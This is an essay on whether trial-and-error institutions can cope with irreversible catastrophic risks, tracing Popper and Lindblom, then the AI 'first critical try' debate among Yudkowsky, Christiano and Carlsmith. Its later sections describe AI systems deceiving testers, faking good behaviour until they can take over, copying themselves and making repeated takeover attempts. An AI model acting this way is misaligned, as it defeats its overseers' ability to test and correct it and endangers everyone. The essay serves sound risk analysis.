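# Whether trial-and-error institutions can cope with fast, irreversible catastrophic risks

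## What trial and error needs in order to work

In trial and error, people try a solution, look for its faults and replace it if the faults are bad enough. Philosophers and political scientists have recommended this method for governing societies as well as for doing science. The recommendation is based on fallibilism, the view that any belief or policy may be mistaken, so people must keep the means of finding and correcting mistakes. A trial-and-error institution acts on provisional policies, looks for their failures and revises them. Elected parliaments, appeal courts and drug regulators all work this way to some degree.

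People cannot learn by trial and error from a mistake that kills everyone, and they learn too late from one that spreads faster than they can respond. Nuclear war and epidemic disease have long been the standard examples, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether such dangers make trial and error unworkable, or only call for more care in a few places, depends on what the method needs in order to work. Those needs are easiest to see in a case where it did work.

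In April 1989 the British government replaced Scotland's household property tax with a flat charge on each adult, and a year later it did the same in England and Wales. The charge was officially called the community charge but was widely known as the poll tax. Rich and poor adults in the same council area owed the same amount, apart from reductions for people on the lowest incomes. Millions of people did not pay. A demonstration in London in March 1990 turned into a riot, and in November Margaret Thatcher resigned as prime minister after a revolt in her party that the tax had helped cause. Her successor's government announced in March 1991 that it would abolish the charge, and in April 1993 it introduced the council tax, which varies with the value of a home. Ministers had gone ahead in England and Wales despite a year of warning from Scotland, and the people jailed for non-payment could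 not get that time back. But the country's councils, courts and parliament were still in working order after the mistake was corrected.

### The case for small steps

The best-known argument for governing by correctable steps comes from the Austrian-born philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994). He proposed piecemeal social engineering, which means reforming through limited changes whose results people can check and reverse. He contrasted this with utopian social engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, which he traced back to Plato. A piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time to fight a specific evil, such as unemployment or disease. J. McKenzie Alexander's *We can work it out* (2024) lists the modest blueprints Popper had in mind, including health insurance, arbitration courts and budgets to counter depressions. Popper counted new taxes among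 everyday social experiments, so the poll tax fits his scheme fairly well, though it was a clumsy experiment.

Popper's main objection to large-scale social planning was that the knowledge it needed did not exist. Such knowledge has to come from experience, he wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), and nobody had enough of it. He also expected unintended consequences. People in institutions do not behave as a plan requires, and larger changes produce more surprises, until the planner is improvising instead of following the plan. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, there is also a political danger. Rebuilding a whole society takes great power, and a government with that much power tends to silence its critics, so it no longer hears what its policies are doing.

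For catastrophic risks, the most important reason to change only a few things at a time is that it makes the causes of a bad result easier to identify. A government that changes one thing has some idea of what went wrong, but it has much less if it changes twenty. A post on the economics website Econlib reproduces a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* in which Popper describes a piecemeal engineer who "knows that we can learn only from our mistakes." The engineer compares the results he expected with the results he got, and refuses any reform so complex that he could not separate causes from effects.

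Popper set no upper limit on the size of piecemeal reforms, as Cornelissen (2014) points out in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*. When he faced the question directly, he said the difference between piecemeal and utopian engineers was one of attitude: the piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while the utopian has decided beforehand that society needs complete reconstruction. Cornelissen regards this as a weakness, because whether a reform was of the right kind then seems to depend on whether it succeeded. Still, the distinction helps show that a reformer is safe if he can see a failure and reverse it, and that the size of a step is only a rough guide to whether he can. A government may be able to unwind a large pension reform at leisure, while a laboratory that makes a minor change to a virus may not be able to reverse it.

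Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, reached a similar position about public administration. His 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" contrasted what officials really do with a textbook method in which an official ranks all the relevant values, surveys every possible policy and picks the best. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, choose one, and return to the problem later. Lindblom defended this practice on the grounds that an official who moves in small steps can estimate the effect of the next step from the effects of the last few, does not have to forecast far ahead, can check each forecast before making another, and can repair a mistake fairly quickly because the next decision is never far off. He admitted that such officials leave a great deal out, but he thought others would catch much of it, since most interests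 in a democracy have some agency or pressure group watching over them.

Another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, replied in 1964 that the method suits only settled conditions, in which present policy is roughly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same from one decision to the next. That restriction seems fair, and new technologies meet those conditions less often than local taxes do. For this reason, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse looked at trial and error with added precautions in their study of how American regulators handled hazardous technologies.

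### Five conditions for correction

The list below of conditions for successful correction is this report's reconstruction, based on Popper's and Lindblom's reasoning and on cases like the poll tax. Neither of them wrote such a list.

1. Someone able to correct the error survives it.
2. Someone notices the error.
3. Someone identifies its cause.
4. The correction arrives before the harm passes the point of recovery.
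5. The lesson applies to the next trial.

The poll tax met all of these conditions. Parliament survived the failure, and the riot and unpaid bills made it obvious. The cause was clear because the government had changed one tax and the complaints were about that tax. The harm built up slowly. The lesson carried over to the council tax because the new tax involved the same councils and households. Transfer is the degree to which a lesson from one trial holds for a later and more dangerous one. It was easy here because the later trial was no more dangerous than the first.

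Trial and error requires survival, a condition so easily met in ordinary politics that people rarely mention it. Popper's theory of democracy is still relevant to this condition. He wanted institutions that would keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and he described democracies as "governments of which we can get rid without bloodshed". In Cornelissen's account of Popper, a tyranny is a government that its subjects can remove only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means they cannot remove it. An electorate that votes for a tyrant therefore makes an unusual kind of error, because the voters may all survive it but they have lost the means to correct it.

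Noticing an error and finding its cause require good feedback as well as alertness. Soviet planners had plenty of figures, but they judged factories by the quantity of raw material they used. As Alexander recounts, sofas got bigger and chandeliers got heavier, and by 1957 Khrushchev was complaining about chandeliers that threatened to pull out of the ceiling. The Econlib post uses the writer David Epstein's distinction between kind learning environments, where the rules are stable and feedback is quick and accurate, and wicked ones, where feedback is late, missing or misleading and conditions may change from year to year. Its example of a wicked environment is American health care, which the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav describe as the product of decades of patching, in which each reform addressed a fault in an earlier one and introduced a new fault. One could defend Popper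 by replying that legislators who cannot tell which patch caused which fault have already broken his rule about separating causes from effects, but this would also show that the rule is much harder to follow than it sounds.

Feedback also leads to correction only if the person who gets it has a reason to act on it, which affects how quickly errors are corrected. The response delay, *D*, is the time from the start of an error to an effective correction, including the time people take to detect the error, decide what to do and do it. Correction works when *D* is shorter than *R*, the time the harm takes to become irreversible. For the poll tax, *D* was four years, counting from the first Scottish bills, and a good part of that delay was due to reluctance. Britain could still recover after four years because *R* was very long. Taking small steps does not by itself make *R* long.

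Alexander argues that Popper offered a false choice between fixing single problems and rebuilding everything, and so overlooked interlocking problems, where a remedy for one makes another better or worse. He borrows the idea of a landscape from evolutionary biology. Each point is a combination of policies, and its height is how well a society does under them. A reformer who only ever steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, which may be far below the highest peak, and reaching a higher one can mean going down first. His examples of governments that took on many problems together without planning every detail are Roosevelt's in the New Deal and Attlee's after the Second World War. He may well be right, but a society stuck on a low hill has failed to improve while still being able to survive and learn. It can notice that it is stuck and try a bolder set of policies the next year.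 If anything, his remedy makes mistakes harder to correct, because a government that changes many policies at once will find it harder to tell which of them caused the result.

### How a danger can break the conditions

Irreversibility, speed and the lack of a second try undermine trial and error in different ways, though people often treat them as one property when arguing about catastrophic risk.

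Irreversibility can prevent people from correcting a harm in time. If a harm is permanent from the moment it occurs, *R* is zero for that harm and no response is quick enough to undo it. People can only prevent more of it, though they may still notice what happened, find out why, and do better next time.

Speed, like permanence, can prevent correction in time. A quick enough response would avert lasting harm, but the institutions are too slow. A legislature that next meets in the autumn, for example, cannot stop a bank run that lasts a weekend. Speed also makes noticing and diagnosis harder, because officials may have to act before they know the cause. But whether a risk is too fast, unlike whether its harm is permanent, depends partly on the institution. A government can respond faster, for instance by preparing decisions in advance, or it can slow down the process it is trying to control.

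When there is no second try, the survival condition fails, and so does the last condition, because there is no later trial in which anyone could apply the lesson. Some researchers argue that building an AI system far more capable than people would be a trial of this kind. If they are right, people would have to rely on theory or on what they learned from earlier, lesser failures. The argument then depends largely on whether those lessons apply to the more capable system.

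These differences require a distinction between two kinds of disaster. The first is irreversible harm, which nobody can undo but which people and institutions may survive and learn from. The Soviet collectivisation of agriculture is an example. It killed some 10 million people, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly through famine and partly through the killing of peasants who resisted. Many governments and economists, inside and outside the Soviet Union, survived and could study what forced collectivisation does. But survival only gave them a chance to learn, and not all of them did. China's leaders collectivised farming in the 1950s, pushed it much further at the end of the decade, and brought on a still larger famine.

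An irrecoverable failure destroys or disables those who would have learned from it and corrected it. The clearest example is a nuclear war that ended civilisation. A survivable failure leaves the ability to learn and correct intact, however terrible it is in other ways. The line between them is not always sharp, since a war might leave some people alive but without a functioning government or science.

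Whether trial and error works also depends on who is supposed to learn. When a ship sinks with all hands, the crew is lost, but the shipping industry survives and can learn from the failure. Popper's theory of learning in *All Life is Problem Solving* (1999), a collection of mostly late talks, relies on this distinction. In a 1972 talk, he described learning in three stages: a problem, attempted solutions and the elimination of the failures. He insisted on the plural "solutions". Most mutations kill the organism that carries them, but a species still adapts because it consists of many organisms carrying many mutations. Humans can eliminate errors with less loss of life. In a 1985 lecture, Popper contrasted an amoeba, which dies of its mistakes, with Einstein, who could write a theory down, look for the error in it and discard the theory instead of dying himself.

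Trial and error works in nature despite many irrecoverable failures because each failure removes only one of a great many trials. It stops working when a single trial includes everyone, or when the people running it cannot examine the idea on paper and have to live through the result.

### Popper on mistakes that end civilisation

Popper considered mistakes of that size and returned to them repeatedly in his last decade. In the 1985 lecture he said that a nuclear war might come long before anyone had taken a step along the road to peace. He recalled the physicist Niels Bohr assuring him, in about 1952, that the atom bomb would keep the peace. Popper said he had not shared Bohr's optimism, but that so far Bohr had been right. In a 1992 interview with *Der Spiegel* he said that modern weapons could annihilate mankind, but he thought it more likely that "some microbe will polish us off", and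 that this could happen very quickly.

In the same interview, Popper discusses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a near miss. He believed that Khrushchev had planned a devastating attack on the United States and that the radiation would have killed everyone in the world. The details of his account are unreliable. He supposed that the warheads in Cuba were copies of the physicist Andrei Sakharov's "Big Bomb", several thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the warheads on the medium-range missiles there had a yield of about a megaton, a small fraction of that. Most historians of the crisis also do not think that Khrushchev intended a first strike. Still, the passage clearly shows that Popper recognised a kind of political error after which nobody would be left to correct anything.

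Popper's response to nuclear weapons was prevention. In a lecture in Seville in 1992 he urged civilised societies to cooperate in keeping the peace and to monitor closely the spread of nuclear weapons. He called this "our first duty", because otherwise civilisation would disappear and humanity soon after it. In the *Spiegel* interview he also asked for a task force of civilised states, because "force must be used to stop the bomb being used". He did not propose letting the weapons spread and adjusting the policy afterwards. The preface he wrote in July 1994, two months before his death, suggests why. The First World War had led to the Kellogg Pact, in which states renounced war, and the Second had led to the United Nations. Humanity survived those wars and built new institutions in response. With nuclear weapons in the world, he wrote, the only alternative to lasting peace was annihilation.

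Neither the interview nor the preface explains how this fits with piecemeal engineering. Monitoring weapons fits easily, because it is aimed at one definite evil and inspectors can revise their rules when a state evades them. Popper told an audience in Berlin in 1993 to be prepared for the United Nations to make mistakes. On this reading, governments keep experimenting with the means of prevention and exempt only the war itself. The use of force is harder to reconcile with piecemeal engineering. A war to stop a state from getting the bomb causes deaths that no later correction can undo, and the government that starts it is acting on a forecast of what the other state would have done, although Popper had told his interviewers at the outset that no one should make prophecies.

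## The argument that some errors allow no second try

Popper treated nuclear war as an exception to trial and error, but he did not say what other risks might be exceptions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described the whole class in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. A worldwide recession hurts nearly everyone, but people can recover. A genocide may kill everyone in one nation, but the rest of humanity survives. An existential risk threatens everyone and allows no recovery, because the outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The second half of this definition covers futures in which people survive but can never again improve their situation.

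Bostrom thought people were badly prepared for existential risks because they had learned about danger from predators, poisonous food and epidemics, and more recently from car accidents, two world wars and the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl. All of these left survivors who could change their habits and laws. Human extinction has never happened, so people have had no chance to adapt their fears or institutions to it. He concluded that the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable" for existential risks, and that people have to foresee the threat and pay to prevent it.

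Nobody can learn from an extinction, but trial and error might still help prevent one if people learn from smaller disasters of the same kind. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of one that would destroy the species. But he thought that most of the serious risks had no milder version to study. His conclusion therefore depends on a claim about whether lessons from smaller disasters apply to larger ones, which he discussed only in that footnote.

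Bostrom's earliest example of a man-made existential risk was the first atomic test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. We now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. Exploding smaller bombs first would not have helped much, since a reaction that starts only above some threshold may give no sign below it. The physicists instead calculated, correctly, that burning air would lose energy faster than it could produce it.

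Nine years later, American weapon designers badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, which the designers expected to yield 6 megatons and which yielded 15. They had assumed that the more common form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the blast. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though accounts differ on how many. If physicists in the same weapons programme had instead been wrong in their earlier conclusion that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, there might have been nobody left to find the mistake.

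### The first critical try

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The list gives reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all intellectual work, would kill everyone. It is mostly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue goals that are safe for people. Its third item is that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". A try is critical if its failure would be irrecoverable. Here that means running a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong.

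Yudkowsky gives several examples of systems intelligent enough to make a try critical. One can design self-copying molecular machines and has permission to build them. Another can design them without having permission to build them, but it can get onto the internet unaided and pay someone to mix the ingredients. A third can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. In the last two examples nobody has decided to take the risk, and the developers could make the critical try while thinking they are running an ordinary test.

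Yudkowsky thinks that people would solve alignment by trial and error within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He compares the problem to an episode in the history of neural networks. For decades researchers used a fairly complicated mathematical function, the sigmoid, which worked poorly in networks with many layers. Eventually they found that a very simple one, which outputs *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise, worked much better. He expects alignment to have similarly simple, sturdy solutions, but he expects people to find them only after a long run of failures. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept a powerful system that had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

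Yudkowsky gives several reasons why experience with weaker systems will not be enough. Developers train a system by letting it act and then scoring what it did, and they cannot do this with an action that kills them. They have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and hope that the good behaviour holds up elsewhere. Some problems may also not appear while a system is weak. For example, a system that understood its situation might behave well in order to deceive its makers, a strategy that a less capable system would never come up with. Yudkowsky allows that researchers could provoke such problems early in the laboratory and study them. But he doubts that they could do everything this would require, which is to foresee all the dangerous problems, produce every one, and find solutions that still held in a stronger system.

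In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky adds a deadline to this argument. He expects several other developers to be capable of destroying the world about two years after the first one is, so the leader cannot wait until it understands its system. He thinks people face both a deadline and a single try, and that either one alone would be a frightening problem by historical standards.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development at the point where a system, or a group of systems, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align the system before that point, and the alignment has to last after it. To show the limits of testing beforehand, they imagine trying out a co-worker called Bob as mock dictator of a town before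 making him dictator of the country. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could try to fool a system into thinking that its chance to take over has come. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system which falls for the trick is less capable than the one that matters, and that being told about a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. A better method would be to read the system's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That would require a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they grow more capable, and nobody could have tested the second part in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to building several superintelligent systems to police one another, because that plan also has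 to work the first time.

Their comparison with physics shows that a theory can have strong evidence behind it and still fail in untested conditions. Suppose that, before anyone had discovered Newton's mechanics, aliens had offered humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy humanity if the delivery failed. Once physicists had Newton's theory, they would have argued that it was time to send the delivery, citing an enormous number of successful predictions. The only evidence against the theory would have been a few oddities, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The delivery would still have failed, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. The authors doubt that any regulator would have dared to refuse permission because of Mercury's orbit, which is partly why they want the work stopped altogether.

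### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

By 2026 Yudkowsky thought that many people in AI safety still misunderstood the point. On 4 May that year he published a long and bad-tempered post to explain it. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, used three historical failures to isolate different parts of the difficulty. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.)

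The Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976 and finished its main mission that November, but it kept sending back weather reports for years. Because no technician could visit it, engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 controllers sent an update to help it manage an ageing battery. A command that NASA calls faulty overwrote information the lander needed to point its antenna, and it could no longer receive signals from Earth. *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, from JPL, records that engineers tried for several months to regain contact and then gave up. Yudkowsky's point is that the repair destroyed the radio link needed to make further repairs. He says the antenna had lost its aim at the orbiter overhead, which cannot be right, because the orbiter's mission had ended two years earlier, according to JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded*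 (1980), but this mistake does not affect his point.

Viking 1 is a clear example of losing only the means of correction. The engineers were alive, noticed the failure at once, and had a good idea of the cause, but like voters who have elected a tyrant, they could no longer undo their mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that a way of fixing mistakes later makes an inaccessible machine less dangerous to rely on, but the machine is still inaccessible, and any fault in the fixing mechanism brings back the original problem. The same applies to plans that depend on developers being able to retrain a misbehaving AI system or switch it off. One commenter asked why tests on a replica had not caught the error, and another replied that the engineers were short of time because letting the battery run flat would have ruined it.

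Mars Observer illustrates the gap between tests and real use. NASA launched the probe, which Yudkowsky says cost $813 million, in September 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. By his account, the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could spin a probe in a centrifuge and put it in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce on Earth eleven months of weightlessness after the stress of a launch. It also had experience from earlier probes, exact knowledge of the relevant physics, and years of careful planning. Yudkowsky grants that these all helped and that the mission would have failed much sooner without them, but they did not prevent the loss.

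France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its eastern border, in 1929, applying what it had learned in the First World War. French commanders thought that an army would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the forested Ardennes, which would leave time to move troops into its path. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell before it could use what it had learned about the gap in its defenses. The French had underestimated their response delay *D* and overestimated the time *R* that the harm would take to become irreversible.

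Yudkowsky also uses the case to answer people who say that AI will allow many tries because it will develop gradually. A war contains thousands of small fights, and no country falls because it loses one soldier, but France had only one try at the war as a whole. He compares this to an athletic shoe company, which can redesign a bad shoe many times but usually goes bankrupt only once. The German advance was also gradual, in that battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between them.

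Several commenters disputed the history. One, relying on military historians, wrote that the French built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, where their field army could meet it, and that the forts succeeded. On that view, France lost because its army lost the decisive battle, which the forts were never meant to win. Another commenter asked whether the weak point in the Ardennes decided that battle, and whether French war games had exposed it beforehand. The popular story that the Line was useless is wrong, but on either account the French plan failed in use and the government had no chance to revise it, so the example still supports the argument.

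None of the three failures was irrecoverable for humanity, because each left people outside it who could learn from it. NASA flew versions of many of Mars Observer's instruments on a later probe, Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. France was liberated because its allies were still fighting. Yudkowsky acknowledges the point for Mars Observer, saying that the mission was a single try for the people who had staked their careers on it but obviously not for humanity.

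### The argument in steps

Put together from these texts, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Above some level of capability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone or overpower them for good, so a failure there is irrecoverable.
2. Every test whose failure people would survive takes place under different conditions from those above that level.
3. Nobody has a theory of AI good enough to predict, from such tests, how a system will behave above that level.
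4. So the first attempt above that level will probably fail.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. They show that developers would be going ahead without knowing whether their system was safe, which does not mean it would probably be unsafe. Someone who eats an unfamiliar mushroom does not know whether it is poisonous, but the chance that it is depends on what share of mushrooms are. Yudkowsky also needs the claim that most ways of building such a system would give it goals that are fatal to people. He believes this, and the MIRI list opens with his reasons, which are that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, that almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and to get people out of its way, and that current methods cannot aim a system at the right goal. These claims about AI would need defending even if everyone agreed that there is only one try.

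Historical cases such as the loss of a space probe don't support the first premise, because whether an AI system could overpower humanity depends on what such systems can do and how well people defend themselves.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, because people cannot count on surviving a test that could kill everyone. They can still dispute how much the difference in conditions matters. Mars Observer shows that a difference that looks minor to experts can wreck a project. AI adds a difficulty that spacecraft do not have, because an AI may realise that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a valve behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion. A borrower who would steal the billion may still repay the ten dollars, because he can see that only the larger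 loan is worth stealing.

The cases support the third premise only by comparison. NASA's engineers understood their valves and vapours far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model, and they still lost the probe. Yudkowsky infers that AI developers, who face a bigger jump with a weaker theory, will do worse. He also says that scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside language models, yet an aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing would refuse, because there is no adequate theory of how such a virus would work. The comparison is reasonable, but its strength depends on how good the theory of AI is now and how fast it is improving. Another commenter, who put the odds of failure on current plans at 80 or 90 per cent, said that much of his remaining hope lay in interpretability, the study of what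 goes on inside AI models, because researchers might use it to catch a failure before it became fatal.

Yudkowsky claims that people will not learn enough from weaker systems, though he accepts that they will learn something. Item 3 of the MIRI list says that we can gather "all sorts of information" from them beforehand, and the 2026 post repeats that earlier probes taught NASA a great deal. A commenter who defended him compared the claim to asking whether the month's sales will cover the rent, which does not imply that sales don't help to pay it. He does not say that developers should work everything out from pure theory, and he denies ever having held that view. He also points out that a mathematical guarantee drawn from tests lapses as soon as conditions change. Some of the misunderstanding of his claim may be his own fault, because the later items of the 2022 list are so pessimistic about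 what weak systems can teach that a reader could easily take "not enough" to mean "nothing". Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, two researchers who answered that list, both stressed how much people can learn from failures they survive.

### How likely a single try is to fail

The most common complaint in the comments on Yudkowsky's post was that it shows how a problem can be hard but not how hard this one is. Several commenters agreed that there will be a critical try and that people will learn something beforehand. They wanted to know how much of that learning carries over, which cannot be judged from three examples chosen because they failed. The same history contains successes. Viking 1 was the first American spacecraft to attempt a landing on Mars, and it landed successfully even though nobody could rehearse the landing there. Viking 2 also landed successfully a few weeks later. Yudkowsky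 himself says that space probes succeed more often than not.

One commenter, a former aerospace engineer, gave rough failure rates for cubesats, which are small, cheap satellites. Of those launched up to about 2009, around half either never made contact or went silent within days. The rate later fell to about a fifth, mainly, he thought, because companies launched many copies of one design and universities bought parts that had already flown. His explanation supports Yudkowsky's view that retries matter a great deal. The figures also show that a first attempt at something unfamiliar can fail about half the time, which is alarming if everyone's life depends on it but is far from certain failure.

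Another commenter distinguished two properties that the phrase "first critical try" combines. A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first try to the extent that it differs from everything before it. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, whereas the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the International Space Station is hardly one, though it is still critical because the astronauts aboard would die if it failed. This suggests reducing the danger through realistic tests, which make the critical try less of a first, and through monitoring or backup defences, which make it less critical.

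By his own estimates, much of his pessimism comes from factors other than the difficulty of a single critical try. He would give people about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at one such try if the only thing against them were the usual bias towards optimism. But he expects several, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next and any of them could go wrong. If each try fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one third, that is 56 per cent for two tries and 87 per cent for five. His estimate of 80 or 90 per cent also reflects poor understanding, company secrecy and, above all, competition between developers.

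One sceptic asked whether any extinction risk would not count as a single try. If people fail to deflect a huge asteroid, humanity dies out, so calling the problem "one-shot" seems to add nothing to calling it an extinction risk. The most useful reply was that a critical try is one in which the attempt itself tends to prevent further attempts. If a first mission to deflect an asteroid misses, people can learn from the miss and try again if time remains, but a superintelligence, once launched, may stop anyone from launching a better one. By this definition, a risk can threaten extinction and still leave plenty of room for trial and error until the deadline.

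A commenter who broadly shares Yudkowsky's pessimism objected that having only one try does not settle the odds of success. Germany in 1940 also had one try, with an untried plan, and it succeeded. Each side in a war for survival gets a single try, and one of them usually wins. The odds also depend on how hard the task is. Winning a war only requires making fewer mistakes than the enemy, whereas a spacecraft has to withstand every physical condition it meets. The commenter thought AI alignment was more like the spacecraft, but that the post had not argued for this. A second commenter added that the weaker side tends to have a better chance in a single contest than in a long series. A poor chess player may win one game against a good one but will almost never win a long match. If AI systems turn out to be the stronger side, people would be better off with one contest than with many.

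An AI system trying to seize power might also have only one try. It would not have tested its plan in the real world, it would have no record of earlier takeovers to learn from, and people might shut it down if it failed. Some commenters replied that a large enough advantage in ability removes this problem, just as an adult doesn't need a second try to beat a baby at chess. Others answered that a computer can simulate chess exactly because the rules are fixed, but nobody can simulate how eight billion people will react. They added that the first system to make an attempt may be only slightly more capable than it needs to be.

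But AI systems, unlike humanity, might get more than one attempt. A failed plot might go unnoticed, or the system might already have copied itself elsewhere, and later systems could try again even if people destroyed the first. One commenter guessed that AI systems would get between ten and a thousand attempts. Humanity would lose for good if any one of them succeeded or wrecked civilisation, even if the AI did not survive.

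The objection is strongest for systems near the threshold. Under the first premise, failure is irrecoverable above a certain level, but an AI system just above that level might well bungle its attempt. People would then have survived the kind of failure that, according to the argument, they cannot learn from. They might still not learn from it. One commenter feared that companies would treat a series of clumsy attempts as computer security lapses and fix only those, while later AI systems learned from the same attempts how to do better.

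## The argument that survivable failures can teach enough

Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky's 2022 list within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed with much of it, including that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup, and that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought people could learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. He objected that Yudkowsky often slid from saying the first critical try must succeed to the much stronger claim that people can learn nothing beforehand.

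He pointed to problems that researchers could already make progress on, as in any other field. They could safely study toy models of alignment failures, which are small artificial cases. They could also work toward unmet standards for understanding the inside of a neural network and try to answer open theoretical questions.

Yudkowsky never denied that people can learn something, so the dispute is about whether they will learn enough. Several of Christiano's other disagreements with him bear on that. Yudkowsky expects developers to train a system while it is weak and then rely on it once it is far more intelligent. Christiano expects them to keep training it as its intelligence gradually rises, so it is never very far from conditions it has already met. He also expects that before any AI system can design molecular machines, earlier systems will have done things nearly as impressive, and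 some will have sped up alignment research.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most directly about deception. Yudkowsky does not expect weak systems to show it spontaneously, while Christiano answers that researchers can study it in advance. Another critic of the list added that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and try again. Small children do this when they deny eating chocolate that is still on their faces. But developers who penalize only the deception they detect could end up with systems that deceive better, just as a parent who punishes only the lies he detects may end up with a child who lies better.

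Christiano's reply is less reassuring about institutions. He wrote that people usually settle technical disagreements slowly, by seeing what works and having failures "thrown in our face." But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concluded that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not so much harder for scientists. A laboratory may find a fault and its cause while the company that owns it has no pressing reason to wait for a remedy. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to rise to a challenge of this kind, but the response to COVID made him less confident.

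### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, began *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) with a very broad definition of a critical try. An action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it rests on that assumption and would lead to a failure that people regard as critical if the assumption were false. By this definition, sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker assumes that the water is not poisoned and will learn nothing if he is wrong. Nobody worries about it, because the assumption is almost certainly true.

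The same holds when everyone's life is at stake. Carlsmith imagines a small experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake, but that is no reason to cancel it when all the evidence indicates it is harmless.

Suppose instead that the evidence about the volcano was unclear, and that the scientist put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. Going ahead would be reckless, but survival might not depend on her skill, because the volcano might be stable however she did the experiment. Carlsmith thinks that some attempts at alignment could be like this. The usual ways of training AI systems may not produce ones that fake good behaviour to gain power later, in which case developers would survive without having solved that problem. He still calls it extremely scary to proceed on such a hope.

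People sometimes get hard things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. He says they generally manage it by first working in safer settings that are similar enough to teach them what they need. NASA rehearsed the landing thoroughly. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. In a simulated landing that July, controllers wrongly called off the descent because of a computer alarm, and an engineer then listed which alarms mattered. When similar alarms went off during the real descent later that month, the controllers told the crew to carry on. Some earlier lessons came from fatal failures, such as the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test and led NASA to redesign its capsule.

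Practice was enough for the moon landing but not for the Mars Observer probe, which Yudkowsky uses to argue that practice is not enough. In both cases the outcome depended on whether the practice included the conditions that turned out to matter. Carlsmith says a core part of the worry about AI is that people will not learn enough in safer settings. He treats this as separate from the claim that there is a critical try. He thinks a particularly important possible reason is that AI systems may be working against people's attempts to find out what the systems want.

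### How many AI systems it would take

Carlsmith then asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. He ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of an agent or group to overpower all others if it tried. Until AI systems have such an advantage, any attempt at a takeover would fail. He distinguishes four forms of the advantage, which leave people very different amounts of time to correct a mistake.

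An AI agent with a unilateral advantage could take over without help from any other. For example, a system might improve itself, copy itself onto many machines and pull far ahead of everything else before anyone could respond. Since there would be no time for correction after it acted, people would have to act earlier, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single system could win. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible and worth working towards.

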